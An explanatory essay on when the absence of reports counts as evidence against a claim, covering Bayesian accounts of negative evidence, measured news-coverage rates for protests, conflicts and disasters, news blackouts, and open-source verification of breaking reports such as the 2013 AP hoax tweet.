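An argument from ignorance infers that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it, or false because nobody has proved it. Logic textbooks often treat this as a fallacy. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a bad argument, but "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" can be a good one. They argue that the difference is explained by the probabilities rather than the form of the argument.

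Their mathematics also explains why positive evidence usually feels stronger. If a report starts out 50% likely to be true and d is larger than f, finding corroboration is stronger evidence than finding none whenever d is smaller than 1 − f. With d at 50% and f at 2%, corroboration makes the report 96% likely to be true, while silence makes it only 66% likely to be false. A very sensitive but error-prone search reverses this. With d at 99% and f at 10%, corroboration makes the report 91% likely to be true, and silence makes it 99% likely to be false.

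In the first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. One character gave another a reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced the second character should be. The researchers varied whether the argument was positive or negative, how reliable its source was and how strongly the second character already believed the conclusion.

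| What the researchers varied | Mean ratings |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative argument | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| More or less reliable source | 5.58 and 3.21 |
| Stronger or weaker prior belief | 4.47 and 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but only the reliability of the source had a large effect. Participants marked negative arguments down by about a quarter of a point. The experiment can't show whether that was the right amount, since nobody knows the true probabilities for topics like these. It also didn't vary how thoroughly anyone had looked. An earlier experiment by Oaksford and Hahn did, and it found that fifty studies that found no effect convinced people more than one such study.

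The second experiment tested arguments of the same form as the one about ghosts, in which a lack of denial supports the claim that something exists. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. Suppose the organiser reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. That means little if nobody has replied yet, but it becomes stronger evidence that he will come as more people reply, and is good evidence once everyone has.

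Each of 72 students rated arguments about a library catalogue, a patient's medical notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Negative evidence never convinced them as much as a direct statement that something was so, but the type of silence they found more convincing depended on the record. For the library, arguing that a book was there because the catalogue didn't list it as absent scored 6.16, while arguing that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list it as there scored 4.0. The order was reversed for two of the other records.

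An agent should therefore ask what a record is for. If the bridge is missing from a register of closed roads, that suggests it is open, but its absence from a list of recommended routes is hardly any evidence either way.

Hahn and colleagues argue that the ghost argument is weak because no available test is good at detecting ghosts, and because ghosts were unlikely to begin with. Some philosophers say the argument fails because it shifts the burden of proof onto the doubter, but Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument as weak without explaining why.

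### Complete records and partly complete ones

The philosopher Douglas Walton gives the example of a traveller who wants to know whether the 13:00 train from London King's Cross to Newcastle stops at Hatfield. The timetable doesn't list Hatfield, so the traveller concludes that the train doesn't stop there. This inference works because the railway lists every scheduled stop.

Computer scientists built the same step into their programs in the 1970s. Under a rule called negation as failure, a program treats a statement as false if it fails to prove the statement from its database. The rule is safe only if the database contains every relevant fact. The assumption that it does is called the closed-world assumption. *Arguing from Ignorance*, a book chapter that defends some arguments of this type, lists that assumption among the conditions for using them rationally.

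A closed-world program does not estimate probabilities, so it would still return "no" if a printer's error had left Hatfield out. Tuzet (2015), in *On the Absence of Evidence*, draws a legal distinction that applies here between concluding that something is plausibly true and deciding to treat it as true. A court may have to treat a charge as unfounded because nobody has proved it, whatever the judge privately believes.

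Tuzet also finds an ambiguity in Walton's general form of the argument, which begins "If A were true, then A would be known to be true". This could mean that people would know A after a complete investigation, or that they would know it now. The first reading is plausible but useless without a complete investigation. People use the second, which is often false. An agent that reasons from "someone would know if the bridge had fallen" to "so I would know" has switched from the first reading to the second.

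The open-world assumption avoids false denials, but under it a traveller could never learn from an ordinary timetable that a train passes through Hatfield without stopping.

A database can avoid both problems by recording which of its parts are complete. In 2024, Simon Razniewski and colleagues surveyed ways of doing this for large collections of facts. Many of these collections are drawn from the web and have gaps. Some methods explicitly mark parts of a collection as complete. Others use statistical patterns or clues in text to estimate how much is missing, for instance when an article says that someone has three children but the database names only two.

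Such statements can be combined. Suppose one register covers every closed road north of a city's river and another covers every closed road south of it. An agent needs both to conclude that the whole city is free of closures, and at least one of them must also cover the bridge across the river. If neither does, the agent cannot tell from the registers whether the bridge is closed.

Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld built this kind of bookkeeping into software agents in the 1990s. The computer systems these agents worked on were too large for them to have complete information about everything, so the agents recorded which parts their information fully covered. After an agent had listed every file in a folder, it could conclude that a file missing from the list was not in that folder, without listing the folder again. The list did not support any conclusion about folders the agent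 had not yet listed.

The agents also had to keep these records up to date. Suppose an agent knows the size of every file in a folder and then moves in a file whose size it doesn't know. It still has a complete list of the files but not of their sizes, so it can't say that no file there is larger than a certain size. Likewise, an agent that checked a road register at two o'clock should not still rely on that check at five.

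### Missing observations and missing arguments

In 2009 the philosopher of science Elliott Sober used likelihood ratios to assess absent evidence, including gaps in the fossil record. Failing to find a fossil midway between two species is evidence that they don't share an ancestor, but it may be extremely weak. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* attributes this weakness to how rarely fossils form, which makes gaps likely even if the species are related.

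Sober also discusses a fishing net with holes so wide that small fish always escape. A catch with no small fish is then just as likely from a lake full of them as from a lake with none. Similarly, a search tool that never returns local news will show no local coverage of an event whether or not it happened.

Sometimes an agent is missing an argument rather than an observation. For example, it might find nobody who has explained why a new and recently inspected bridge would fall. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can lower its probability. Their proof treats the number of good arguments that exist as unknown and relies on three conditions. A larger number must make the claim more probable, and it must make a searcher less likely to find no argument. Once the number is known, failing to find an argument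 must give no further information about the claim.

Suppose there are either no good arguments for a claim or three, with equal probability. The claim is 20% likely to be true if there are none and 80% likely if there are three, so its overall probability is 50%. A searcher is certain to find none if there are none, and has, say, a 25% chance of finding none if there are three. If the searcher finds none, the probability that there are none rises to 80%, and the probability of the claim falls to 32%.

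However long the search for a good argument continues, the probability of the claim in this example can't fall below 20%, because a claim can be true even if nobody has a good argument for it. Bridges, for example, sometimes collapse for reasons nobody foresaw. A missing news report can lower the probability of a collapse much further, because the collapse itself would lead to reports.

Eva and Hartmann consider the objection that if a lack of good arguments for a claim shows that it is false, someone could equally point to a lack of good arguments against it and conclude that it is true. They agree that a person who counts only one kind of missing argument usually reaches a biased conclusion. The exception is a case where only one side would produce arguments. They cite the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who held that proving there are no green goblins just means having no reason to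 believe in them. They call this view controversial when applied to God.

News coverage is more clearly asymmetric, because newspapers report when a bridge falls but hardly ever report that one is still standing. A search for "bridge still standing" will therefore find nothing on an ordinary day, and finding nothing is not evidence of a collapse.

### When people take silence as proof of concealment

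Earl Warren told Congress on 21 February 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous. He argued that the attacks must be "timed just like Pearl Harbor was timed" and that the quiet was lulling the country into a false sense of security. The United States interned Japanese Americans that year.

Warren's mistake is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose that, before looking at the record, an official gives a 10% probability to a secret network of saboteurs. If it exists, there is a 30% chance that it would wait and a 70% chance that it would already have attacked. The absence of attacks rules out a network that attacks early. The probability of a network that waits rises slightly, from 3% to 3.2%, but the probability of any network falls from 10% to the same 3.2%. Warren was right that if there was a network, it was a patient one, but he treated this as a reason to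 believe that there was a network.

People do the same when they say that the authorities are hiding a bridge collapse. The agent can include that possibility in its calculation. With a 30% prior and a 95% detection probability, silence lowered the probability of a collapse to 2.1%. If there is also a 1% chance that someone could hide a collapse from every source the agent can search, the chance of silence after a collapse rises from 5% to almost 6%, and the final probability rises to about 2.5%. To keep the estimate at 26%, the agent would have to believe that officials could hide such a collapse about 79% of the time, even though they would need to stop drivers, ambulance crews and everyone with a view of the river from reporting it.

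Adding concealment to a story also lowers its prior probability, because it can't be more probable that the bridge fell and officials hid it than that the bridge fell. With the same figures, the prior probability of a hidden collapse is 30% of 1%, or 0.3%. Each further claim, such as that the city's newspapers are all keeping the secret, lowers it again.

An agent can reasonably suppose that reports were concealed if it has grounds other than the silence. For example, an army controls access to its own depot, and a government that has just imposed a news blackout has shown that it can suppress reports. The agent should then lower d, preferably before it searches, so that an empty result can't influence the value it chooses. But even certain concealment normally only makes silence uninformative. In the bridge example, it would return the estimate to its initial value of about 30%. To raise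 the estimate above that, the agent needs positive evidence, such as an order telling local editors not to mention the bridge.

Silence can be stronger evidence of concealment when other evidence already shows that the event happened. Duncan discusses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog does not bark. The missing horse already shows that there was a theft, and Holmes concludes from the silence that the dog knew the thief. Duncan notes that Holmes concludes this too quickly, since the dog might have been asleep, or drugged like the stable boy. Similarly, if an agent has a genuine, dated photograph of the fallen bridge but finds nothing published by the local press for hours, it has reason to consider censorship, but it should also consider a power cut at the newspaper or a fault in its own search tool.

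## How often do real events go unreported?

Even a perfect search finds nothing about an event that nobody has written about. An agent therefore needs to know how often the press covers events of that kind to set a detection probability. Researchers measure this by checking how many events on a list compiled independently of the news, such as a police file or a military log, were covered by the news.

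The share of real events that get reported doesn't depend on how the agent searches. To get d, the chance that it would find a report if the event had happened, the agent multiplies that share by the chance that its search would find a published story.

### Protests and other public events

*Images of protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and three national television networks. These outlets covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. The strongest predictors of coverage were crowd size and how closely the protest fitted an issue already in the news. The chance that a march of a given size is reported can therefore change from one month to the next.

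*From Protest to Agenda-Building*, the 2001 follow-up by Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, reports that roughly 2% of Washington demonstrations get any media attention. The figure appears in passing in a working draft, with no calculation, so it is safest to read it as "a few in a hundred". According to the draft, crowd size had little bearing on coverage. This contradicts the 1996 paper, but evidence from another city supports the earlier finding.

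Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, studied news coverage of public events in Madison, Wisconsin, then a city of about 200,000 people with two daily newspapers. They collected permits and log entries from the city's police agencies for 1994, read all 130,000 entries in one emergency log, and found 382 public events, from rallies to fun runs. They searched a newspaper archive for each event using every detail in the police record, and counted even one mention within 15 days of the event as coverage. This search can have missed few published stories, so its results closely reflect what the papers printed.

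The papers covered 32% of the events. They favoured events that were large, involved conflict, had business sponsors or took place in the centre of town. Rates varied widely by type:

| Type of event in Madison | Number | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rally | 9 | 78% |
| Fair, sale or commercial promotion | 15 | 73% |
| Ceremony | 34 | 59% |
| March | 11 | 54% |
| Protest without a permit | 24 | 33% |
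| Vigil | 5 | 20% |
| Concert or performance | 91 | 11% |

Some of these groups are tiny, and coverage of one more vigil would have doubled that rate. The police files also recorded 76 fights involving ten or more people, which Oliver and Myers left out of their totals. They had found only two of these fights in the media, though they hadn't yet searched exhaustively. If a resident reports a brawl outside a bar, newspapers will almost never have covered it.

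The two papers had separate reporters and different politics but covered mostly the same events. One covered 116 and the other 104, and 99 of these appeared in both. Of the 266 events missing from the first paper, the second covered only five, or about 2%. It would have covered about 27% of them if the papers had chosen events independently. An agent that finds nothing in one local paper should therefore expect to learn very little from checking the other.

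The 32% coverage rate could be too high or too low for an agent's purposes. Police lists are incomplete, and the study can't include events that neither the police nor the papers recorded. If most of those events were small, the true coverage rate was lower. But an event that someone reports to an agent is probably more striking than the average entry in a permit file, so papers would be more likely to cover it. The figures are also more than thirty years old. Many local papers have closed since then, while phones have given bystanders another way to document events.

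### Attacks in wartime

The phone network affects what gets reported. *A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2015) checked which attacks in a military dataset of almost all insurgent attacks in Afghanistan had appeared in the international news. Attacks in places with mobile phone coverage were more likely to be reported.

Uneven reporting can mislead anyone who counts attacks from news stories. Suppose 100 attacks take place in an area with phone coverage and 100 in an area without it, and the press reports 60 of the first group and 30 of the second. The area with phones will appear twice as violent. Weidmann found an error of this kind in his data, where phone coverage seemed to increase violence in the news-based records but had no effect in the military ones.

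He expects the gap to shrink as attacks become more severe, because an attack that kills twenty people will make the news with or without a phone signal. An agent therefore has good reason to lower d for a minor ambush in an area without a phone network, but less reason to lower it for a massacre there.

The size of the effect may vary between places. *Communication Technology and Reports on Political Violence*, a study of African conflict data from 2008 to 2010, found that access to communication technology improved reporting only slightly. However, the study measured how precisely records dated each event, so it could not cover events that nobody reported.

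Published reports can also be hard to match to the event. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Weidmann compares news and military records of 1,077 deadly clashes in Afghanistan. The news-based data placed only about half of them within 15 kilometres of the true location, and the errors were larger in thinly populated areas. The two sources agreed on the number of casualties in about half the cases. An agent that searches for one village by name may miss a report that places the event in a neighbouring village, so it should search for the district too.

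### Disasters abroad

Foreign news is much more selective. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg searched an archive of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN for 5,212 natural disasters that happened in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The disasters came from an international database, which required each one to meet at least one of several criteria, such as killing ten people or affecting a hundred. A story counted if its headline or summary named both the country and the type of disaster, and it aired between two days before the event and forty days after it.

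The networks covered around 10% of the disasters, including about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. More than 15% of disasters in Europe and in South and Central America made the news, compared with less than 5% of those in Africa and the Pacific. Ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage has to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage.

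Some disasters also go unreported because other news takes up the airtime. In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the day a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting heavily and ignored the storm, though a year earlier they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Across the dataset, a disaster during the Olympic Games was about five percentage points less likely to make the news.

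That is a large effect for the victims, and Eisensee and Strömberg show that it also reduced their chance of receiving American relief. But it hardly changes what an agent can infer from silence on American television, which was already almost useless as evidence against a foreign disaster. If coverage falls from 10% to 5% and false confirmations are rare enough to ignore, the likelihood ratio of silence rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. Timing matters more for an agent that checks only one day's news, because 85% of the disasters that the networks covered appeared on only one day.

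The internet hasn't removed these preferences. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) measured how much foreign coverage of a country rose in the three days after a disaster there, using 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Coverage rose by 7.4% after earthquakes, 2.9% after technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. The paper detected no reliable rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The published version, which covers more than 2,600 disasters, reaches similar conclusions, according to the University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026).

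These percentages aren't detection probabilities, because a flood can produce several foreign articles without noticeably changing the total for a country that is in the news every day. But the results do show that d depends on where the agent's sources are based. In Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that kills 100 people in Bangladesh gets about as much extra attention in Germany as one that kills 43 in Italy. In the Indian media, a storm that kills 45 in Bangladesh gets as much extra attention as one that kills 100 in Italy. Social ties between countries account for part of the difference.

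Even so, the type of disaster, its death toll, its length and the ties between the two countries together explained only about 19% of the variation in coverage. An agent that knows all of these can predict only roughly whether foreign newspapers covered a particular flood.

### How quickly the first traces appear

People who feel an earthquake often post about it within seconds, and seismometers independently record when it happened, so earthquakes are a good test of how fast an event can leave a trace. *An analysis of Twitter messages in the 2011 Tohoku Earthquake* (2011) reports that the first posts, in Japanese, came about two minutes after the earthquake began. The first in English followed less than a minute later.

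Scientists at the US Geological Survey built a detector that watched for sudden rises in tweets containing the word "earthquake". Earle, Bowden and Guy (2011) report in *Twitter earthquake detection* that it found 48 earthquakes in five months, about 75% of them within two minutes, with two false alarms. An article on Twitter's company blog describes a later version that ignored any tweet with a link, a number or more than seven words, because people who have just felt the ground shake write very little. It detected the 2014 earthquake in Napa, California, in 29 seconds.

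The agency's catalogue lists 5,175 earthquakes for the same five months, so the detector found fewer than one in a hundred. Most of the rest were too weak or too remote for many people to notice. A lack of tweets is therefore almost no evidence against an earthquake somewhere in the Pacific, though it is very good evidence against a strong one under a city. The USGS team treats a lack of tweets from a populated area as a good sign of a false alarm.

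On 4 December 2025 the USGS early warning system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) confirms that no such earthquake happened. Phones buzzed as far away as San Francisco, but Coast FM's *'Drop and cover' earthquake alert turns out to be false alarm* (2025) reported that police near the supposed epicentre had noticed no shaking. KSL's *USGS says Nevada quake report was false, blaming automatic system's error* says this was probably the first time the agency had reported a completely bogus earthquake.

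With a record like that, an agent could reasonably have given the alert a 99% chance of being right. The police statements were direct evidence against it, but silence alone could have outweighed even such a reliable source if it came from a search that would almost never miss a real earthquake. Suppose the agent had searched live posts from the area and found nobody who had felt anything. If the chance of that result after a real earthquake of that size was one in 10,000, the probability that the alert was right would have fallen from 99% to about 1%. If the chance was one in 20, the probability would have fallen only to about 83%.

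Details of an event take longer to appear than the first signs that it happened. After the 2019 earthquakes at Ridgecrest, California, researchers used tweets to map the damage by county. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) notes that the map took about 12 to 14 hours to stabilize. An agent can therefore expect to confirm that a city shook long before it can confirm that a particular building fell.

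Ordinary public events take even longer to be reported. In Madison, only about half of the events that made the papers at any time in an 18-month period appeared the next day. Between 68% and 78% were mentioned within a day before or after the event, and 87% to 90% within 15 days. Some of those mentions were advance notices, which confirm only that somebody planned the event.

### Rough values for common cases

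The table below gives the chance that the named sources publish anything about a real event. "High" means more than 90%. "Low" means less than a third, so finding no report leaves at least two-thirds of the original odds that the event happened. The likelihood ratios assume a search that finds everything published and never returns a false confirmation. A weaker search brings them closer to one.

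| Level | Event and sources | Chance of coverage | Likelihood ratio of silence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Strong earthquake under a city, live social media | Over 99% | Under 0.01 | Estimated |
| High | Bridge collapse in a large city, local news after two hours | About 97% | 0.03 | Estimated |
| Middling | Rally in a mid-sized city, local papers | 78% | 0.22 | Measured by Oliver and Myers |
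| Middling | March in the same city | 54% | 0.46 | Measured by Oliver and Myers |
| Middling | Protest without a permit in the same city | 33% | 0.67 | Measured by Oliver and Myers |
| Low | Earthquake or eruption abroad, US network news | About 30% | 0.70 | Measured by Eisensee and Strömberg |
| Low | Protest in a remote town, any news outlet | About 27% | 0.73 | Estimated |
| Low | Drought or epidemic abroad, US network news | Under 5% | Over 0.95 | Measured by Eisensee and Strömberg |
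| Low | Demonstration in Washington, national media | About 2% | 0.98 | Rough figure from Smith and colleagues |

Both high values are estimates based on how many people would notice such an event and how fast people post about smaller ones. Researchers have mostly studied events that the press might plausibly ignore, and nobody seems to have compiled a list of city bridge collapses and checked how many went unreported. An agent therefore relies on the least directly measured values when it most confidently concludes that an event did not happen.

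### When someone suppresses the news

All these rates hold only if editors are free to publish and choose what interests them. Sometimes people who know about an event agree to keep it quiet, and then even a major story can have a low detection probability.

On 10 November 2008, the Taliban kidnapped New York Times reporter David Rohde, Afghan journalist Tahir Ludin and their driver outside Kabul. The newspaper believed that publicity would put the men in more danger, so it did not report the kidnapping and persuaded other large news organisations not to report it either. They stayed silent for more than seven months, until Rohde and Ludin escaped from a compound in Pakistan in June 2009.

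Wikipedia was harder to control, because anyone can edit it. Within days an anonymous user added the kidnapping to Rohde's page and cited an Afghan news agency. Other editors removed it, the user put it back, and administrators eventually locked the page. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, helped organise the removals at the newspaper's request. He later said it helped that no outlet Wikipedia's editors regarded as reliable had carried the story.

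Someone who heard about the kidnapping that winter and checked the major newspapers and Wikipedia would have found no mention of it. These two absences were not fully independent evidence, because Wikipedia lacked the news partly because the newspapers had not reported it. The news had still leaked through the Afghan agency's report and the Wikipedia page's public edit history. An agent that suspects a blackout should check sources outside the group that agreed to it, as well as records of what people have deleted.

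The agent also has to suspect a blackout. Kidnappings of journalists are a known exception to normal coverage. A month before Rohde's capture, kidnappers near Kabul had seized Mellissa Fung of the Canadian broadcaster CBC, and news organisations had kept that quiet too until her release. Suppose an agent gives the report of a kidnapping a 50% prior and uses the usual 95% for d and 2% for f. Silence lowers the probability to about 5%. If the agent allows a 60% chance that the press would hide a real kidnapping of this kind, the chance of silence after a real one rises from 5% to 62%, and the final probability is about 39%.

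A government that controls the press can enforce silence without asking anyone to cooperate. Kim Jong Il, the leader of North Korea, died on 17 December 2011, and state television announced it at noon on 19 December. South Korea watches the North more closely than almost any other country does, but its president was visiting Japan for part of that time, and its intelligence chief later admitted to learning of the death from the broadcast. On 18 December, anyone who dismissed a rumour of Kim's death for lack of unusual signs would have been wrong.

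In April 2020 similar rumours spread about his son and successor, Kim Jong Un. He had missed the 15 April ceremony for the birthday of his grandfather, the country's founder, and news outlets reported that he might be gravely ill after heart surgery. Some commentators said he was dead. The South Korean government said it had detected no unusual signs in the North. On 2 May state media published pictures of him opening a fertiliser factory the day before.

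South Korea had better grounds for its conclusion than it would have had in 2011. Kim had been out of sight for nearly three weeks, which gave more time for signs to appear, and officials were looking for them after the rumours began. Officials also believed that he was staying near the coastal city of Wonsan, where satellite images showed a train that was probably his, so they were not relying only on the absence of signs.

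Being right doesn't prove that the lack of unusual signs was strong evidence. Suppose an analyst had started with a 20% probability that Kim was dead or dying, and thought there was a 50% chance of seeing unusual signs if he was and a 10% chance if he wasn't. Seeing none would have lowered the probability only to about 12%. The analyst would already have expected Kim to reappear, partly because he had vanished for about forty days in 2014 and then returned with a walking stick.

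## How do open-source investigators use missing corroboration?

The satellite images that suggested Kim Jong Un's train was near Wonsan are typical material for open-source investigation. Investigators in this field check claims using information that anyone can lawfully see, buy or request, such as social media posts, photographs, maps and public records. PITG's *The Need for an OSINT Protocol for Journalists* (2026) adds websites that track ships and aircraft, and argues that method matters more than tools. (OSINT stands for open-source intelligence.)

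The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), is a manual for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses. The European Journalism Centre developed the *Verification Handbook* for journalists and aid workers in emergencies. Both deal mainly with checking material that somebody has already found. To treat missing material as evidence too, an investigator has to ask what else would be online if the event had happened.

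### Checking a breaking report step by step

Suppose an agent receives a photograph of a collapsed bridge in a large city and a message saying it fell an hour ago. The agent should first look for the origin of the report, because forty posts may all repeat a single earlier one. OHCHR recommends calling the earliest version an investigator finds the "first copy found online", since someone may have deleted an older copy or shared it in a private group. Poynter's (2016) red flags for breaking news include news outlets that cite other outlets. The News Literacy Project (2023) advises readers to ask whether reporters verified a story's disputed details independently or only repeated what officials said.

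According to notes in LINKS Community Center's *Verification Handbook*, journalists should start by assuming that material from the public is inaccurate or out of context. That rule is sensible for deciding what to publish, but an agent that follows it and also lowers its prior because nobody has confirmed the report yet will count the missing confirmation twice.

Next, the agent should list the traces that a real collapse would leave. If it writes the list before searching, it can't decide after a failed search that a missing trace never mattered. For a large city, the list might look like this, with rough guesses for the times:

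| Trace of a real collapse | When it should be visible |
|---|---|
| Posts and videos from people nearby | Within minutes |
| A blocked road on live traffic maps | Within minutes |
| A notice from the police or transport authority | Within an hour |
| A local news story with its own photographs | Within two hours |
| Diversions on the bus company's website | Within a few hours |
| A satellite image showing the gap | After a day or more |

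The first row relies on people uploading what they see straight away. *Verifying User-Generated Content*, a chapter of the Verification Handbook, describes this habit as a change from the past, when people filmed an event and sent the film to a news organisation if it asked.

Not everyone can record an event or post about it online. OHCHR therefore asks investigators to find out which platforms, phones and media people in the area use, and who lacks access to them. Lieber Institute's *Strengthening Atrocity Cases with Digital Open Source Investigations* notes that the Berkeley Protocol's annexes help investigators do this, including by considering how access differs by gender, geography, ethnicity and age. The amount of online evidence also depends on the kind of event. An eviction happens in the street, where a neighbour can film it, but sexual violence often happens in private, and a woman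 who shares a phone with male relatives may not write about it. OHCHR warns that some groups may be "doubly invisible online". For such events, an agent should expect few posts and give little weight to finding none.

The agent then searches for each trace separately. Search engines give different results depending on the wording, the device and its location, so OHCHR recommends using several engines, varying the queries and searching for keywords in every relevant language and script. It also tells investigators to track their searches and record the terms and engines that led to relevant material. An agent that uses a lack of results as evidence should record its failed searches just as carefully.

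For each missing trace, the agent should ask whether it would be visible yet. An hour after the collapse, a lack of videos from the riverbank is strong evidence against the report, but a lack of satellite images is no evidence. The agent can check again later. OHCHR calls this monitoring, and recommends keeping a fixed list of sources and searching them at set intervals. It also expects investigators' reports to acknowledge "any gaps that may exist in online content".

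Finally, the agent should look for signs that the bridge is standing, such as a live traffic camera or a bus that has just crossed it. It can also check the photograph by comparing the buildings with a map and seeing whether the shadows and weather fit the claimed time. If the photograph is old or comes from another city, the agent has one less reason to believe the report. That wouldn't show that the bridge is standing, though, because people sometimes attach the wrong picture to a real event.

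### Noticing what the list leaves out

An agent can only search for traces it has thought of. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a book published by the CIA, explains why this is a problem. Heuer's work is still widely influential among intelligence analysts, according to *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (Niemoczynski, 2025).

Heuer recommends starting with several hypotheses and asking what an analyst should expect to see, or not see, if each were true. When expected evidence is missing, the analyst should ask why. The event may not have happened, or such evidence may not normally be observable, someone may be concealing it, or nobody may have looked for it. For example, when analysts judge whether a country is about to attack, the preparations it hasn't made may be more informative than the ones it has.

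People are bad at noticing such gaps. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a fault tree, a diagram of everything that could go wrong with a system, for a car that won't start. Its seven main branches included a flat battery, a faulty fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

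A second group of mechanics saw the same tree with three main branches removed. They should have put all the cases from the missing branches under "all other problems", but they put only half of them there. If the missing branches accounted for 40 cars out of 100, for example, the mechanics would have added about 20 to "all other problems" and blamed the other 20 on the causes still shown. People who weren't mechanics did even worse.

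An agent could make the same mistake when it explains why a search found nothing. Suppose it considers only that the bridge is standing or that reporters haven't arrived yet, and forgets that its search tool may not cover local news. It will then assign too much probability to the explanations it did consider, including that the bridge is standing. A written checklist of reasons a search might find nothing would help, as long as the agent also leaves some probability for reasons that aren't on it.

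### Explosions at the White House, April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers posted a false report on the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies media around the world. It reported two blasts at the White House and an injury to Barack Obama, who was then president. The times below are in US Eastern Time and come mainly from Carrier Management (2013) and the Associated Press (2013).

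| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:07 p.m. | The false message appeared. |
| By 1:10 | Almost all US markets were falling. |
| 1:11 | Dataminr, a firm that scans Twitter for investors, warned of a probable hack. Prices were already recovering. |
| 1:12 | AP announced the hack and called the message false. |
| About 1:13 | Stocks, bonds and oil were back near their earlier prices. |
| About 1:22 | Twitter suspended the account. |

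In those few minutes the Dow Jones index fell about 143 points, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Reuters estimated that the drop briefly cut the value of S&P 500 companies by $136.5 billion, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*. A security expert told KQED that trading programs had reacted to alarming combinations of words without any human decision. About 4,000 people had retweeted the message before Twitter suspended the account, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013).

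No other news outlet had a report similar to the hoax AP tweet, and some analysts told Carrier Management that this was a warning sign. Four minutes is usually too short for missing reports to mean much, but reporters work inside the White House and would have heard an explosion. The message also never appeared on AP's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013).

The missing wire report was probably the stronger evidence, because one would expect AP to send such important news to its customers at least as quickly as to Twitter. Suppose a trader gave the tweet a 95% chance of being true because it came from AP, and thought that if the news were real, there was only a 2% chance that AP would tweet it without putting it on the wire within four minutes. The hackers controlled only the Twitter accounts, so a false report would almost certainly be missing from the wire. The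 odds that the tweet was true would then fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.38 to 1, a probability of about 28%. That is a good reason not to sell shares in a panic, but it isn't enough to call the report false.

Direct evidence showed that the AP tweet was false. Dataminr's warning cited a tweet from a reporter in the White House basement. The Washington Times (2013) reported that AP's Julie Pace told the daily briefing that someone had hacked AP's account, and that Jay Carney, the president's spokesman, said he had just been with Obama, who was fine. Pace's statement meant that readers could no longer treat the tweet as AP reporting, while Carney's was direct evidence about the president.

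Prices had begun to recover before AP's official denial. IBTimes UK's *False Tweet Concerning White House Causes Brief Upheaval On Financial Markets* attributes the recovery partly to traders' growing doubts, but nobody can tell how much of that doubt came from missing corroboration rather than the reporter's tweet. The head of Eagle Intel, a firm in Dublin, told Carrier Management that his company would have passed the message on, clearly marked as a rumour. He pointed out that AP would have written "President Obama" or "Obama" instead of "Barack Obama". US regulators later looked into the effect on the markets, a commissioner told Reuters in an interview carried by the Daily Maverick.

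### A chemical leak in Louisiana, September 2014

On 11 September 2014, people in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of a release of toxic fumes from the Columbian Chemicals plant. St. Mary Now's *Organization in Russia indictments was linked to 2014 St. Mary alert hoax* reported that the alert went out before 8:30 a.m., and Talk Radio 960 AM reported that it urged people to take shelter. Tweets about an explosion at the plant followed.

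The hoaxers also fabricated corroboration. The journalist Adrian Chen told NPR (2015) that they posed as ordinary Americans on dozens of accounts and sent hundreds of tweets. They shared fake videos, a doctored CNN page and a YouTube clip in which ISIS appeared to claim responsibility. Chen traced the operation to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg. According to Boing Boing (2015), the hoaxers had spent more than a month preparing accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, and had invented a news outlet called "Louisiana News".

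A search for other reports of the explosion would therefore have found plenty. Suppose such a search has a 95% chance of finding apparent corroboration after a real explosion, and a 90% chance after a hoax this elaborate. Finding corroboration then multiplies the odds that the report is true by only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. A trace that hoaxers can't produce is much less likely to turn up after a hoax. They could make a picture of a CNN page, but they couldn't easily put the story on CNN's own website. People also try to mislead AI agents by planting pages.

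Recorded Future's *#ColumbianChemicals Hoax*, an analysis by a company that sells threat intelligence, looked for messages that a real disaster would have produced. None of the tweets addressed the parish sheriff's office or the governor of Louisiana. They addressed 267 accounts, most often a business correspondent at Fox News and the former congressman Ron Paul, with 46 tweets each. Recorded Future suggests that hoaxers avoid local authorities because the authorities would quickly expose them.

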